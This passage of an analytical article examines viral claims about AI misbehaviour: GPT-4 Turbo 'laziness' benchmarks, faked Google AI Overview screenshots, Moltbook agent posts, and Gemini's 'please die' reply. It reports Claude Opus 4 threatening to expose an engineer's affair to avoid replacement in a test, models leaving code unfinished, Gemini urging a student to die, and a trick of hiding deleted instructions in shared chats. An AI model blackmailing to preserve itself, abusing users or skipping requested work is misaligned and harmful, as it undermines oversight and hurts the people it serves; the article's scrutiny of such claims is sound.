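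How strongly Arawjo's larger sample counts against Lynch's result depends on whether "240" is the total number of answers for both months or the number for each month. If it is the total, the power was about 74%, and a failure to find the effect would be unsurprising. If it is the number for each month, finding nothing is real evidence against an effect as large as Lynch's, though not against a smaller one.

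### A date effect is not a winter break

Even if Lynch's result is sound, it doesn't show that GPT-4 was imitating people's holidays. He compared only two months, and almost any small change to a prompt can alter what a model writes. To connect the difference with winter, he would have had to test the other ten months and find that answers got shorter around the holidays. He would also have needed more than one coding prompt, because 477 answers to the same prompt give a precise figure only for that prompt. Each run cost about $28, according to Ximalaya Technology Team, and the expense discouraged bigger experiments.

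Later work makes an arbitrary date effect quite plausible. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, changed only the date in the system prompts of six open models. They turned off random sampling, so any difference between two runs came from the date. Switching between two dates from 2024 to 2026 changed the length of an answer by 5% to 27% on average, depending on the model. Moving the date by one day changed whether the model got a question right in a median of 4.3% of cases. Most of these changes cancelled out, so total scores moved by only about two percentage points.

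The models shared no seasonal pattern. January dates had an unusually large effect on one small Llama model, and the year affected two others more than the month did. Zahran and colleagues didn't test GPT-4, but their results show that a date can affect a model even if it hasn't learned anything about how people behave at that time of year.

The timing of the complaints doesn't fit a winter break either. They began in November, and the Tom's Guide article *ChatGPT will be ‘much less lazy’ in future* notes that the models didn't immediately return to normal in January.

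The effect was also too small to explain the complaints. Arawjo made the same point, saying users wouldn't have noticed the difference, according to SlashGear's *Here Is The Reason Behind ChatGPT's Lazy Responses*. With a standard deviation of 630 characters, a randomly chosen December answer would be shorter than a randomly chosen May answer about 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Lynch counted characters without checking whether the programs were complete. Shorter code isn't necessarily unfinished, so the count couldn't show whether developers were getting comments in place of functions.

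### Measuring unfinished code

The Aider project, an open-source harness that lets programmers edit code by chatting with a model, did check for completeness. Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* describes a benchmark of 89 tasks designed to provoke the behaviour. Each task requires the model to move a long method out of a class in a large Python file and into a separate function. An automatic check then tests whether the file is valid Python and whether the new function is about as long as the old method. If the model has replaced part of the code with "include original method body", the function is too short and the task fails.

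Aider usually has the model write out a block of text to find and a block to replace it with. Using this format, the November GPT-4 Turbo passed 20% of the 89 tasks and left lazy comments in 12. When Aider switched to *unified diffs*, a standard format that marks removed lines with a minus and added lines with a plus, the score rose to 61% and lazy comments appeared in 4 tasks. Aider's developer guesses that a format meant for a program to read discourages informal notes to a human. The improvement shows that the model was capable of writing the code it had left out.

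Users had been trying other remedies, such as telling the model that they had no hands. Semafor wrote that this one "definitely" worked. When Aider added a prompt saying that the user was blind, had no hands, would tip $2,000 and feared truncated code, the scores fell with both formats.

However, the benchmark's score measures more than laziness. When the model scored 20%, it failed about 71 tasks but left lazy comments in only 12, so most of the failures must have had other causes, such as edits that Aider couldn't apply correctly. The count of lazy comments measures laziness more directly, although 12 and 4 are small numbers.

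None of this shows that GPT-4 had *become* lazier, which requires a comparison with an older version. Aider also tested the June snapshot, which scored 26% with the usual format and 59% with unified diffs. But 28% of the tasks involved files too large for the June model to read, so it could not have scored above 72%. Of the remaining tasks, it passed about 36% and 82%, respectively. This suggests that the older model was better at this kind of work, as the people complaining believed. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the November model, though, because the files the June model couldn't read were the largest and perhaps the hardest. Aider did not publish a comparison of both models on the smaller files alone or a count of the June model's lazy comments, either of which would have avoided this problem.

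Models still left work unfinished long after that winter. Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o for a 1,000-word analysis and got 326 words. With an extra instruction to be exhaustive and a higher temperature, it wrote 988. They used only three prompts and changed both settings at once, so the experiment can't show how often this happens or which change made the difference. It does show that a later model fell well short of an explicit request it was able to meet.

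### The January update

On 25 January 2024 OpenAI released a new snapshot, `gpt-4-0125-preview`. OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) said it would complete tasks such as writing code more thoroughly and was "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness' where the model doesn't complete a task". The company did not give a cause or any measurements.

OpenAI's acknowledgement of the fault in its own model is the strongest support for the complaint. Together with Aider's tests, it confirms that the November model sometimes left work unfinished. It is less certain how much worse the model was than its predecessor, and OpenAI never explained the cause.

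It is also unclear whether the update worked. Aider's *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version* reports that the new snapshot scored worse than the November one with unified diffs and better with the older format. The lower score doesn't establish the laziness claimed in the title, since badly formatted edits could also have caused it. But the results don't support OpenAI's claim that the new snapshot wrote more thorough code either, at least for people using the format that had worked best.

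Many of the people who had complained didn't get the new version straight away. TechRadar's *Has ChatGPT been getting a little lazy for you?* pointed out that the fix applied only to the GPT-4 Turbo preview. On 4 February Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that GPT-4 in ChatGPT "should now be much less lazy", again without figures.

In April OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo with Vision, which passed 34% of the refactoring tasks. Aider's *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision is a step backwards for coding* (2024) called it the laziest of the GPT-4 Turbo models by a significant margin. On Aider's ordinary coding exercises, which are short, it did nearly as well as the other GPT-4 models, scoring 62% against their 63% to 66%. Aider kept the November snapshot, the main target of the winter's complaints, as its default because it was "by far the strongest coder of the GPT-4 models".

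## Faked and misattributed screenshots since 2024

A viral screenshot may show text that no model produced, or real output without the instructions that led to it. Complaints that GPT-4 was lazy, by contrast, were about text the model had really written.

### How a screenshot can mislead

The simplest way to fake a screenshot is to edit the web page in the browser, which takes a few seconds. The browser displays the new words in the same style as the old ones, so inspecting the image rarely reveals the edit. The edit exists only on the faker's screen, and reloading the page restores the real answer, so a checker should ask for a shared chat link.

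A cropped screenshot is harder to catch than a fake one because the text is genuine. If someone tells a chatbot to play a robot that hates its owner, asks how its day is going, and posts only the second exchange, the reply looks spontaneous because the role-play instruction is missing. Even the full conversation may not explain a reply, since many chatbots let users save instructions that apply to every new chat without appearing in it. If sending the same messages from a new account never produces a similar reply, the original was either rare or caused by something not shown.

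A screenshot's caption can also name the wrong model. Many apps run on other companies' models, and anyone can run an open model on their own computer with any system prompt. The interface, the date and the model name in the settings are useful clues. Asking the chatbot which model it is helps much less, because models sometimes name the wrong developer.

People also retell laboratory tests as things that happened to real users. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published with the model in May 2025, describes a test in which the model played an assistant at an invented company. The model read emails showing that it was about to be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair, and it often threatened to expose the affair. The model did write the threats, but the engineer didn't exist, and Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options.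 As a news story, "Claude blackmailed an engineer" is therefore a false alarm, though the test is real evidence of how the model behaved under that prompt. Such stories are usually the easiest to check, because the researchers have published the set-up.

### Google's AI Overviews, May 2024

Google launched AI Overviews on 14 May 2024. A language model writes these summaries using the highest-ranking pages, and they appear above ordinary search results. Within days, people were sharing screenshots of absurd and dangerous answers.

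Liz Reid, Google's head of search, responded at the end of the month in Google's *AI Overviews*. She wrote that people had shared "a very large number of faked screenshots", including some that showed dangerous answers about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant, and depression. She said Google had never produced those answers.

A New York Times article included one of the fakes, which appeared to show Google responding to a search about depression by suggesting a jump off the Golden Gate Bridge. The newspaper published a correction on 24 May, which the AI Incident Database (2024) preserves with the article. Four days later, The New Daily (2024), an Australian news site, still listed the answer as one users had received.

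The correction relied on a Google spokeswoman's statement that the result was fake. Google had an interest in saying so, and outsiders couldn't inspect its logs. But the company admitted that several other embarrassing answers that month were real, which makes its denial more believable.

Google reported "a very large number" of fake screenshots but didn't say how many screenshots it had examined or what share were fake. The Decoder's *Google admits flaws in its "AI overviews"* changed "a very large number" to "most". O'Brien (2024) reported in the Associated Press article *Google makes fixes to AI-generated search summaries after outlandish answers went viral* that a few of the fakes had spread widely. Most of the famous examples could have been real even if there were thousands of fakes.

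Several of the famous screenshots of Google's AI Overviews were genuine. Google confirmed that an overview had recommended glue for making cheese stick to pizza, and Fortune (2024) traced the advice to an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. Another overview recommended eating at least one small rock a day, based on a satirical article that a geological software company had republished on its website. According to Liz Reid, Google's head of Search, hardly any serious pages discussed how many rocks a person should eat, which made the satirical article more likely to be used.

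Other errors did not come from jokes. When an AI researcher asked how many Muslims had been president of the United States, Google named Barack Obama, repeating an old conspiracy theory. Google removed that answer for violating its content policies. The Decoder reported that Google also recommended drinking urine to pass kidney stones. Paul Knoepfler, a biology professor, complained that Google's summary of stem cell therapy for knees read like an advertisement for unproven clinics.

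The New York Times also reported that an overview gave 2005 as the year Andrew Jackson, who died in 1845, graduated from college. The newspaper relied on a screenshot posted to X, as it had in its mistaken report about the bridge.

Reid advised anyone who saw a suspicious screenshot to run the search themselves. Doing so could confirm a real answer, but it could also easily make a genuine screenshot look fake, because Google was removing real answers that week. The New York Times repeated six searches that had previously produced overviews and found that only one still did, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. It noted that results could also vary by user and location.

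Trying similar wording works better than repeating the original query. Google took down the kidney stone answer after it went viral, but The Decoder still got the same advice by searching for "how to pass kidney stones fast". A saved copy of the results page, with the date and exact query, would have been even better evidence.

Digital Citizen's *Google AI Overview Mistakes Flock Camera Memes for Facts* describes a 2026 case in which Google repeated online jokes that Flock surveillance cameras contained pounds of copper. The same search now returns an answer rejecting the claim, so anyone checking an old screenshot would see a result that contradicts it.

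In *Some goofy results from 'AI Overviews' in Google Search*, Willison wrote that he had heard AI companies use the term "screenshot attacks" internally for bugs whose biggest risk is an embarrassing screenshot. The term fits the rock answer, which few people would follow, but not the kidney stone advice.

### Were strange searches to blame?

Google first said that the viral examples came from "generally very uncommon queries" (quoted in Fortune, 23 May). Reid later added that some people had typed nonsensical searches, apparently to provoke errors.

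This explanation fits the question about rocks well. Reid pointed to Google Trends, a public record of search volumes, as evidence that practically nobody had asked it before the screenshots spread. The explanation fits the other questions less well. People with kidney stones do search for ways to pass them, and cheese sliding off pizza is an ordinary cooking problem. The question about Muslim presidents was unusual, but it had a simple factual answer.

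The Associated Press tested Google by asking which wild mushrooms to eat. Mary Catherine Aime, a mycologist at Purdue University, judged the answer mostly correct but said its omissions could be fatal. For example, it told readers to look for puffballs with solid white flesh, which many potentially deadly lookalikes also have. The AP asked again on 31 May, after Google had announced more than a dozen improvements. The new answer was different, but Aime still found it problematic. This was only one question, on a subject where mistakes are unusually dangerous, but it was a reasonable question to ask.

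Google's fixes also suggest that the searches were not the only cause of the errors. Besides filtering out nonsensical queries, Google limited the use of forum posts and tightened its rules for health topics. Reid acknowledged that the system had sometimes misread web pages. She also said that Google had found policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with overviews, but that figure leaves out any wrong answers that broke no policy.

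A later test gives a better idea of how often AI Overviews gets ordinary factual questions wrong. In spring 2026 the AI start-up Oumi tested it for the New York Times using SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. Fast Company Middle East reports that the latest version was accurate 91% of the time. More than half of the accurate answers linked to pages that didn't fully support them, according to the New York Times article republished by the Miami Herald. SimpleQA's questions weren't pranks, but they aren't a random sample of Google searches, so the 9% error rate may not apply to those searches.

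*Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* describes tests of Google's image search by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity. When Full Fact searched for frames from a video of "destroyed Russian warplanes" that was almost certainly AI-generated, it got several different overviews, none of which mentioned that the footage wasn't real. Google reproduced some of the errors that Full Fact reported, but attributed them to the visual search results that the overviews relied on. That may be correct, but users still received false information from Google.

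### Moltbook, January and February 2026

It was much harder to tell who had written a post on Moltbook than whether a screenshot of a Google AI Overview was real. Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a Reddit-style site where only AI agents were supposed to post. Most ran on OpenClaw, an open-source harness that lets a model act on a schedule without waiting for a user's message. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026), an agent's owner installed a set of instructions from Moltbook. The agent then visited the site at regular intervals, read what was there, and decided whether to post or comment.

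Screenshots soon showed agents claiming to be conscious, founding a religion called Crustafarianism, declaring humans obsolete, and planning to talk in private. Elon Musk called the activity "the very early stages of the singularity".

Harlan Stewart investigated the three most viral screenshots of Moltbook agents discussing private communication by looking for each post on the site and finding out who owned the account. Fortune (2026) reported that two were linked to people marketing AI messaging apps and the third showed a post that didn't exist. The marketers had a motive to write the posts, but owning the accounts doesn't prove that they did. 9to5Mac quotes Stewart's public warning that "a lot of the Moltbook stuff is fake". He works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could be catastrophic, so he had no obvious motive to play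 down alarming behaviour.

According to *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), Moltbook had left its database unsecured, and the news site 404 Media found that this let anyone post under any agent's name. The Daily Dot reported that an X user had shown how they directed their own bot to post a plan to "overthrow humanity".

Fortune (2026) reported that the security company Wiz found only about 17,000 people behind the site's 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 agents per person. Wiz also found that the site did not check whether an agent was an AI or an ordinary script. The number of owners discredits the site's claimed size, but it doesn't show whether people or agents wrote the posts, since one person can own 88 agents that each write their own.

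Stewart told Fortune (2026) that Moltbook's content was probably a mixture of human writing, AI writing, and AI writing on topics chosen by people. Headlines tended to omit the last two categories. Business Today's *Moltbook hype unravels* (2026) cited MIT Technology Review's finding that people wrote the most dramatic posts, and quoted a chief executive who concluded that "posts on Moltbook were fake".

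### Estimating the human share

Ning Li, a researcher at Tsinghua University, tried to estimate how many accounts people were steering. Li collected 226,938 posts from the site's first two weeks and measured how regularly each account posted. An agent on a four-hour schedule should leave fairly even gaps between its posts, while a person who prompts an agent whenever the mood strikes should leave uneven ones. The measure was the *coefficient of variation*:

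$$\text{CoV} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the gaps}}{\text{average gap}}$$

Li treated accounts with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Among the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and 29.9% were unclear. Of all 55,932 accounts, 2.7% looked autonomous, 9.6% looked human-influenced and 82.4% had posted too little to classify.

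A bigger problem is that a fully automatic agent can leave very uneven gaps. Consider four agents that no person ever prompts:

| What the agent does | CoV | Li's category |
|---|---|---|
| Posts at every four-hourly check | 0 | Autonomous |
| Posts at a random half of its four-hourly checks | 0.71 | Unclear |
| Posts every four hours for two weeks, except during a 44-hour shutdown | 1.02 | Human-influenced |
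| Posts every four hours for eight days, then every half-hour for five | 1.20 | Human-influenced |

The second agent has nothing to post at half of its checks. If an agent posts at random with probability $q$ at each check, its CoV is $\sqrt{1-q}$, so it counts as autonomous only if it posts at more than three-quarters of its checks.

The last two rows correspond to real events. According to Li, a security breach closed the site for 44 hours, and the description of the method doesn't mention removing that gap from the calculation. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that Moltbook also changed its recommended interval from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February, in the middle of Li's data. Both events could have caused automatic accounts to be classed as human-influenced, though neither involved a person writing posts.

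Zerhoudi and colleagues found evidence that automated accounts often have irregular timing. Of the 100 most active accounts still running at the end of their study, 99 had irregular timing, with a typical gap of under four minutes between actions. One had performed 58,995 actions, half of them within 0.012 seconds of the previous one, which is faster than anyone can type. The result shows that irregular timing is weak evidence of a human author, though it doesn't directly test Li's measure, because Zerhoudi and colleagues combined posts with comments and Li used posts alone.

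The method can also err in the opposite direction. Someone could write a manifesto and schedule a script to post it every four hours. Li acknowledges this possibility, and also that there was no set of posts with known authors to test the method on.

### Does the shutdown support the estimate?

Li relied mainly on the shutdown to validate the method. When the site reopened, owners had to log their agents back in by hand. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, and Li concluded that people had returned first. Li contradicts this elsewhere by attributing a high autonomous share between 3 and 6 February to automatic agents resuming before people did.

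The long gap could also have produced the 87.7% by itself. For any account that posted both before and after the shutdown, the gap raises the CoV regardless of who wrote the posts.

Even the length of the shutdown is uncertain. The start and end times in Li's methods section are almost 68 hours apart, not 44, and the paper counts comments posted on 2 February, when the site was supposedly offline.

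In two other checks, timing had no significant association with promotional language or other supposed signs of prompting in the posts, or with the type of X account that owned the agent. Li interprets this as evidence that the signals measure different things. That may be true, but it means the timing method has no independent support.

### Who started the viral themes?

Li also searched for the first post on each of six viral themes and compared how common each theme was before the breach and after the restart.

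| Theme | First poster's timing | Fall after restart | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human-seeded |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| Hostility to humans | Mixed | 7.2-fold | Human-seeded |
| "My human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the site |
| Secret languages | Not classified | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

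The paper emphasises that none of the themes began with a clearly autonomous account, but only four first posters could be classified. Only 15.3% of classifiable accounts counted as autonomous, so four picked at random would include no autonomous ones about 51% of the time.

The paper's verdict on hostility to humans depends on the theme's decline. Complex quotes an earlier version that attributed three of the six themes to irregular accounts and called one mixed. The later version raised the count to four by treating a drop of more than half in a theme as a sign of human seeding. But agents also vanished if their owners didn't log them back in, and 75.4% of the accounts that Li first classified as autonomous never posted again in the later data. A theme could therefore have faded even if autonomous agents had written every post about it. People may also have lost interest in it.

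Some of the evidence from the posts themselves is also weak. The first consciousness post discussed error correction in quantum computing and neuroscience, and Li found it too sophisticated for "an untrained system". But the agents ran on trained language models, which can easily write such a post.

Other researchers have been more cautious about who wrote the posts. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found that one account posted 6,384 times in 15 days, which suggests automation, but notes that the study did not verify that every account was non-human. Stewart's checks remain the strongest evidence about particular viral posts. Li's 54.8% is better read as the share of frequent posters with irregular timing than as the share that people controlled.

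The "my human" posts show that people can steer an agent without prompting it individually. Moltbook's instructions suggested that agents "share something you helped your human with today", and many agents wrote about their humans. Around 1 March, the site changed its instructions to tell agents not to post just because it had been a while. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that daily posts then fell by 48%, although they had only four days of data after the change. An agent could therefore write a whole post itself while following instructions that a screenshot of the post would not show.

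## November 2024: Gemini tells a student to "please die"

In November 2024 a Michigan family published a link to a chat in which a reply urged a student to die. Google accepted that its chatbot, Gemini, had produced the reply, but people still argued about why.

The conversation took place on 13 November, according to *Google Gemini sends threatening message to student* (2024). Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old graduate student, began by asking about the difficulties older adults have earning an income after retirement. He continued for about twenty prompts, many of them test questions about ageing and the abuse of elderly people. The last prompt contained two true-or-false statements, one about children in households headed by grandparents and one about whether people's social networks grow as they age. Gemini answered neither and instead produced a 60-word message that began "This is for you,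 human", called the reader a burden on society and a stain on the universe, and ended "Please die. Please."

Reddy's sister Sumedha was with him at the time. Information Age's *Please die Google's AI abuses grad student* reports that she posted screenshots and the link on Reddit under the title "Gemini told my brother to DIE". According to Morales's Tom's Hardware article *Gemini AI tells the user to die*, Sumedha also reported the reply to Google, describing it as irrelevant to the prompt.

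In CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*, Reddy said the message had scared him for more than a day. His sister worried about what it might do to someone who was alone and already considering self-harm. In CBS News' *Michigan college student who was told to "please die" by Google AI*, Reddy said he had used Gemini several times before without trouble and had been asking how to prevent elder abuse.

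Google told CBS News that language models "can sometimes respond with non-sensical responses", and that this was an example. It said the reply had violated its policies and that it had taken action to prevent similar ones. *Gemini under fire after telling user to 'please die'*, in Tom's Guide, quotes a longer statement that Google posted on X. There, Google said the reply appeared to be "an isolated incident specific to this conversation", and that it was still investigating and working to stop people from sharing or continuing the chat.

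### What the link proves

A shared page, unlike a screenshot, comes from Google's server, so it shows that Google's system had stored the exchange. In *The Machine Snaps* (2024), a discussion on the forum MetaFilter, one commenter wrote that the message seemed "so incredibly fake". Another replied that nobody seemed to know how an outsider could fake the link.

The link also let readers scroll through all of the chat's visible exchanges and check what came before the message. Windows Central's *You are a stain on the universe. Please die* gives the chat's title as "Challenges and Solutions for Aging Adults". A participant in the Tom's Hardware forum thread *Gemini AI tells the user to die* (2024) counted 20 exchanges and could still open the page on 18 November, days after Google had promised to restrict it. Tom's Guide nevertheless wrote that the exact details of the interaction "have not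 been disclosed".

A shared page doesn't necessarily contain everything that shaped a reply. According to an undated Google help page, a user can share either one exchange or an entire chat, and the shared version stays as it was when the user created the link. These rules probably applied in November 2024, because the page refers to Gemini Advanced, the subscription Google was selling then. Some users also talk to a *Gem*, a custom version of Gemini with its own saved instructions.

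| What might have shaped a reply | What a reader of the shared page sees |
|---|---|
| An uploaded image | The image, which readers can download |
| A Gem | Its name, and its instructions only if the user includes them |
| Earlier exchanges, when the user shares only one | Nothing |
| An exchange that the user deletes after sharing | No page at all, because the link stops working |
| An exchange that the user deletes before sharing | The help page doesn't say |
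| Voice input, or a file other than an image | The help page doesn't say |

These rules make a Gem an unlikely cause. MSPoweruser's *Shocking Google Gemini response tells user to die* reported speculation that someone had used a Gem to slip in a "malicious prompt". A participant in the Tom's Hardware thread noticed that Google had started letting subscribers upload files to Gems on the day of the chat, which made this seem more plausible. But the shared page would have displayed the Gem's name, and nobody who described the page mentioned one. The help page also says that other people can't continue a shared chat made with a Gem, and strangers did continue this one.

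A hidden document is harder to rule out. MSPoweruser suggested that Gemini might have read a Google Docs file that the shared page didn't show. The help page discusses only images, so shared pages might omit documents. But MSPoweruser had no evidence of such a file and thought the conversation seemed "legit".

### An instruction that someone deleted

The easiest way to get a chatbot to write an insult is to ask for it. One reader of Morales's article suggested giving the chatbot an abusive sentence with typos and telling it to print only the corrected version. A shared chat would show that request unless the user had deleted it first.

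Giuseppe Liguori, chief technology officer of the search-marketing software company SEOZoom, says in the company's *Gemini AI* that he has done this. He told Gemini to give a false answer and adopt an aggressive tone, deleted the part of the chat containing the instruction, and shared the rest. In the shared version, Gemini stated the falsehood and wished death on humanity for no visible reason.

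According to SEOZoom, Liguori told Gemini to name Jim Carrey as president of the United States, but the shared chat named Pippo Baudo, an Italian television presenter, as president of Italy. SEOZoom offers screenshots as proof, which are weak evidence of what a shared link can hide. Still, the trick is compatible with Google's help page. Deleting an exchange after sharing would have disabled the link, but the page describes no safeguard against deleting one before sharing.

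If the trick worked, we can't tell from the link whether Reddy gave Gemini a hidden instruction, because a chat with a deleted instruction would look the same as a chat that never had one. The link would still show that Gemini wrote the message.

Less convincingly, Liguori favours a hidden instruction as the explanation because he thinks such a specific and hostile message is unlikely to have been a random error. He also asks how the message got past Google's filters, but they should have stopped it whether or not someone had asked for it, so their failure is no evidence of a trick. His test shows only that a user could have hidden an instruction. Reddy told CBS News that he had done nothing to incite the reply, and Liguori found nothing in the chat to contradict him.

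Another participant in the Tom's Hardware thread, *Gemini AI tells the user to die*, called it "a fact" that someone had asked Gemini for an example of verbal abuse. They argued mainly that Gemini wouldn't normally have written its earlier answers in that format without special instructions, but they didn't show how it usually answered such questions.

### The word "Listen"

The final prompt looks odd. The statement about grandparents is followed by the label "Question 15 options:", the words "True" and "False" with no space between them, and "Question 16 (1 point)". Then "Listen" appears on its own line, followed by the statement about social networks and another set of options.

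Some people took "Listen" as a command to Gemini to play a hidden recording. One participant in the Tom's Hardware thread called it "a smoking gun" and leaned towards thinking the exchange was a hoax or prank, but admitted that there was no way to check on Gemini's web page whether a recording existed.

A more ordinary explanation is that Reddy copied the questions from a web page. Online tests often have a button that reads a question aloud, and someone who selects the whole question can easily copy the button's label too. This would explain the points, the option labels and the missing space between "True" and "False", while a recording would explain only the word "Listen". When another participant typed "Listen" into Gemini, it seemed to try to connect to YouTube Music and returned links to things to play, which looked nothing like the reply in Reddy's chat.

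A post on Google's developer forum, *Regarding viral post where gemini tells user to "please die"*, agrees that the extra text came from an online test. But it also claims that Gemini recognised that Reddy was cheating and reacted appropriately. The points suggest that the exercise counted towards a grade, but they don't show whether he was allowed to use a chatbot. The chat doesn't support the claim about Gemini's reaction either. Gemini had already answered a series of pasted test questions without hostility, so pasting alone can't explain the last reply.

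The format could still have contributed. The final prompt is a string of fragments with no explicit instruction, so Gemini has to infer that someone wants two true-or-false answers. Such unusual input may make an unusual reply more likely, but testing this would require repeated trials with and without the fragments.

### Could it have happened without a trick?

Liguori's objection that the message was too specific to be random overlooks how much a few unlikely words at the start can change the rest of a reply. If $C$ is the chat up to the last prompt, the probability of the hostile message $M$ is

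$$P(M \mid C) = P(\text{opening} \mid C) \times P(\text{rest} \mid C, \text{opening})$$

Suppose Gemini had a one-in-a-billion chance of starting with "This is for you, human", and that each word after that had a 99% chance of continuing the hostility. The message has 55 more words, so the chance of the hostility lasting to the end would be $0.99^{55}$, or about 58%. Nearly all the improbability would lie in the first five words. These numbers are invented, but the message does look easy to continue, since four consecutive sentences follow the pattern "You are a … on …" with a new insult in each.

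An opening that occurred once in a billion responses would also fit Google's description of an isolated incident. A chatbot that answered 10 million messages a day would produce such an opening about once every 100 days.

This explains how a long, coherent threat could follow from one unlikely step, but not why that step was hostile. *Why is Gemini telling the user to die?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, contains two suggestions. The first is that the chat resembled a science-fiction plot in which someone asks an AI repetitive questions until it loses its temper, a pattern the model could have learned from its training data. This fits the message oddly addressing the reader as "human". The second is that Gemini was giving an example of verbal abuse, since some of the earlier questions were about abuse. This fits the insults, such as calling the reader a burden, but the final prompt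 didn't ask for an example and Gemini didn't introduce the message as one.

Niusha Shafiabady, a researcher in computational intelligence, gave Information Age an explanation similar to the second suggestion. She thought Gemini had failed to answer the question and had written something based on the conversation's negative theme. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI, found the reply more worrying because Google had put a lot of effort into stopping its tools from producing harmful text.

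A commenter in *The Machine Snaps* proposed a more mechanical cause. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once (its *context window*), and software may drop the oldest text when a chat gets too long. The commenter thought this had cut a sentence in half, leaving a fragment about harassment and "verbal intimidation" at the start of the window, where Gemini treated it as an instruction. The commenter first believed the fragment came from Gemini's system prompt, but later acknowledged that Reddy might have pasted it in.

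The chat was probably too short for this. Twenty exchanges of 500 words each would be roughly 13,000 tokens, and a participant in the Tom's Hardware thread said Gemini 1.5 Pro had a context window of at least 128,000. Reddy may have been using a smaller model (MSPoweruser guessed Gemini 1.5 Flash), and products sometimes pass a model less text than it can handle. Even so, the theory works only if the cut fell in exactly the right place and the model ignored everything after the fragment.

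One person asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for its opinion, and Windows Central quoted the answer. Claude suggested that Gemini might have developed a reaction to discussing human vulnerability "in such a mechanical way". This was another guess, since Claude had no access to Gemini's weights or Google's logs.

### Continuing the chat

Google let people continue a shared chat on their own accounts, and some did so to see what Gemini would write next. An X user called Snazzah replied to the hostile message with "But I don't want to". On 15 November another X user, Kol Tregaskes, posted several drafts of Gemini's response. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that Gemini's first response accepted that the user didn't want to die but said it would be "best for everyone" if they did. Another draft included the words "Just do it".

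PPC Land presented this as a new incident that several users had "independently verified". Its account is unclear about what Gemini's three drafts contained. In one place it says that all three were harmful before Gemini fell back on a message about crisis support, and in another that the third draft provided the support.

The larger problem is that these drafts came from a chat that already contained the hostile message. The original question was how likely Gemini was to write $M$ after a series of ordinary homework questions, which is $P(M \mid C)$. With Snazzah's follow-up as $F$, the drafts instead bear on

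$$P(\text{more hostility} \mid C, M, F)$$

The second probability could be close to 1 even if the first were one in a billion. A model tends to continue in the style of the text it has been given, and "But I don't want to" makes little sense except as an answer to a demand that someone die. The three drafts also aren't three separate confirmations, because Gemini wrote them all from the same chat.

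In the drafts, Gemini continued to encourage a person to die even though Snazzah hadn't told it to play a villain, and Google's filters let at least some of the replies through. This weakens Liguori's claim that Gemini needed precise instructions to write like this, although the hostile message had already set the tone. It also suggests why Google wanted to stop people from continuing the chat.

An independent replication would need a new chat containing the same prompts but not the hostile reply. A claim by another X user, sasuke_420, might be closer to this. According to PPC Land, this user found that the harmful replies appeared "pretty often if you have 1 trailing space", and that waiting a while or switching accounts stopped them. A stray space changes the tokens a model receives, so it could plausibly have an effect. But PPC Land doesn't say whether sasuke_420 started a new chat or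 continued the old one, how many times they tried, or how often the same prompt produced a hostile reply without the space. "Pretty often" also fits poorly with Google's description of an isolated incident, unless the user was continuing Reddy's chat.

Liguori simulated ordinary conversations similar to Reddy's, and he got the extreme replies he describes when he gave Gemini instructions. He doesn't say how many conversations he tried, and hostile replies are so rare that he could learn little about them from even a few hundred conversations without one.

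### What Google admitted

Google's statements confirm that Gemini wrote the message. Google could check its own records, and it had no reason to accept responsibility for a forgery. In May 2024 it quickly denied that AI Overviews had produced several viral answers, but this time it said that Gemini "should not respond this way".

The statements are much vaguer about the cause. "Non-sensical" describes the reply, and not very well, since the siblings complained that its meaning was perfectly clear. "Specific to this conversation" could refer to a hidden instruction, an unusual prompt or chance. Google told CBS News that it had acted to prevent similar outputs, but a company can block a type of message without knowing what produced it. SEOZoom reports that Google attributed the message to a "hallucination", a word that doesn't appear in either statement.

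CBS News at first reported the story without mentioning that Reddy might have manipulated the chat. It later added that some people online suspected this and that Google had not responded to specific questions about whether users could manipulate Gemini into giving such a reply. Google's silence is reasonable but limited evidence that it had found no trick. Blaming the user would have been an easy defence, but Google was still investigating when it made the longer statement, and publicly accusing a frightened student of lying would have been risky even if its engineers had suspected him.

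Later records don't independently verify the incident. The AI Incident Database says that Gemini "reportedly" produced the message, and classes the harm as unintentional. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 AI incidents with companies' regulatory filings, quotes press reports that the chatbot produced the message "unexpectedly". It finds that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already disclosed the general risk of toxic content, and codes the revision in Alphabet's next filing as "unspecific".

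The case remains contested because Gemini's output is confirmed but its cause is disputed. The explanation that requires the fewest unsupported assumptions is that Gemini gave a rare reply to a long and oddly formatted chat. It is still possible that an instruction prompting the reply was deleted. If someone proved this, the report of an unprovoked threat would be a false alarm, even though Gemini wrote the whole message.

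Google could have narrowed down the cause by checking its logs for deleted exchanges and uploaded files. If it found none, it could have run the same model on the same 20 prompts many thousands of times, then removed the stray text or the questions about abuse to see whether hostile replies became rarer. Google didn't mention such a test in either of its statements.

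## Autumn 2025: Anthropic and OpenAI investigate complaints of decline

Google never explained why Gemini wrote its message. In autumn 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI investigated complaints about their own models and published much fuller accounts. Anthropic found three bugs in Claude's serving layer. OpenAI found several small problems in Codex, its programming agent, but no large one.

### A month of complaints about Claude

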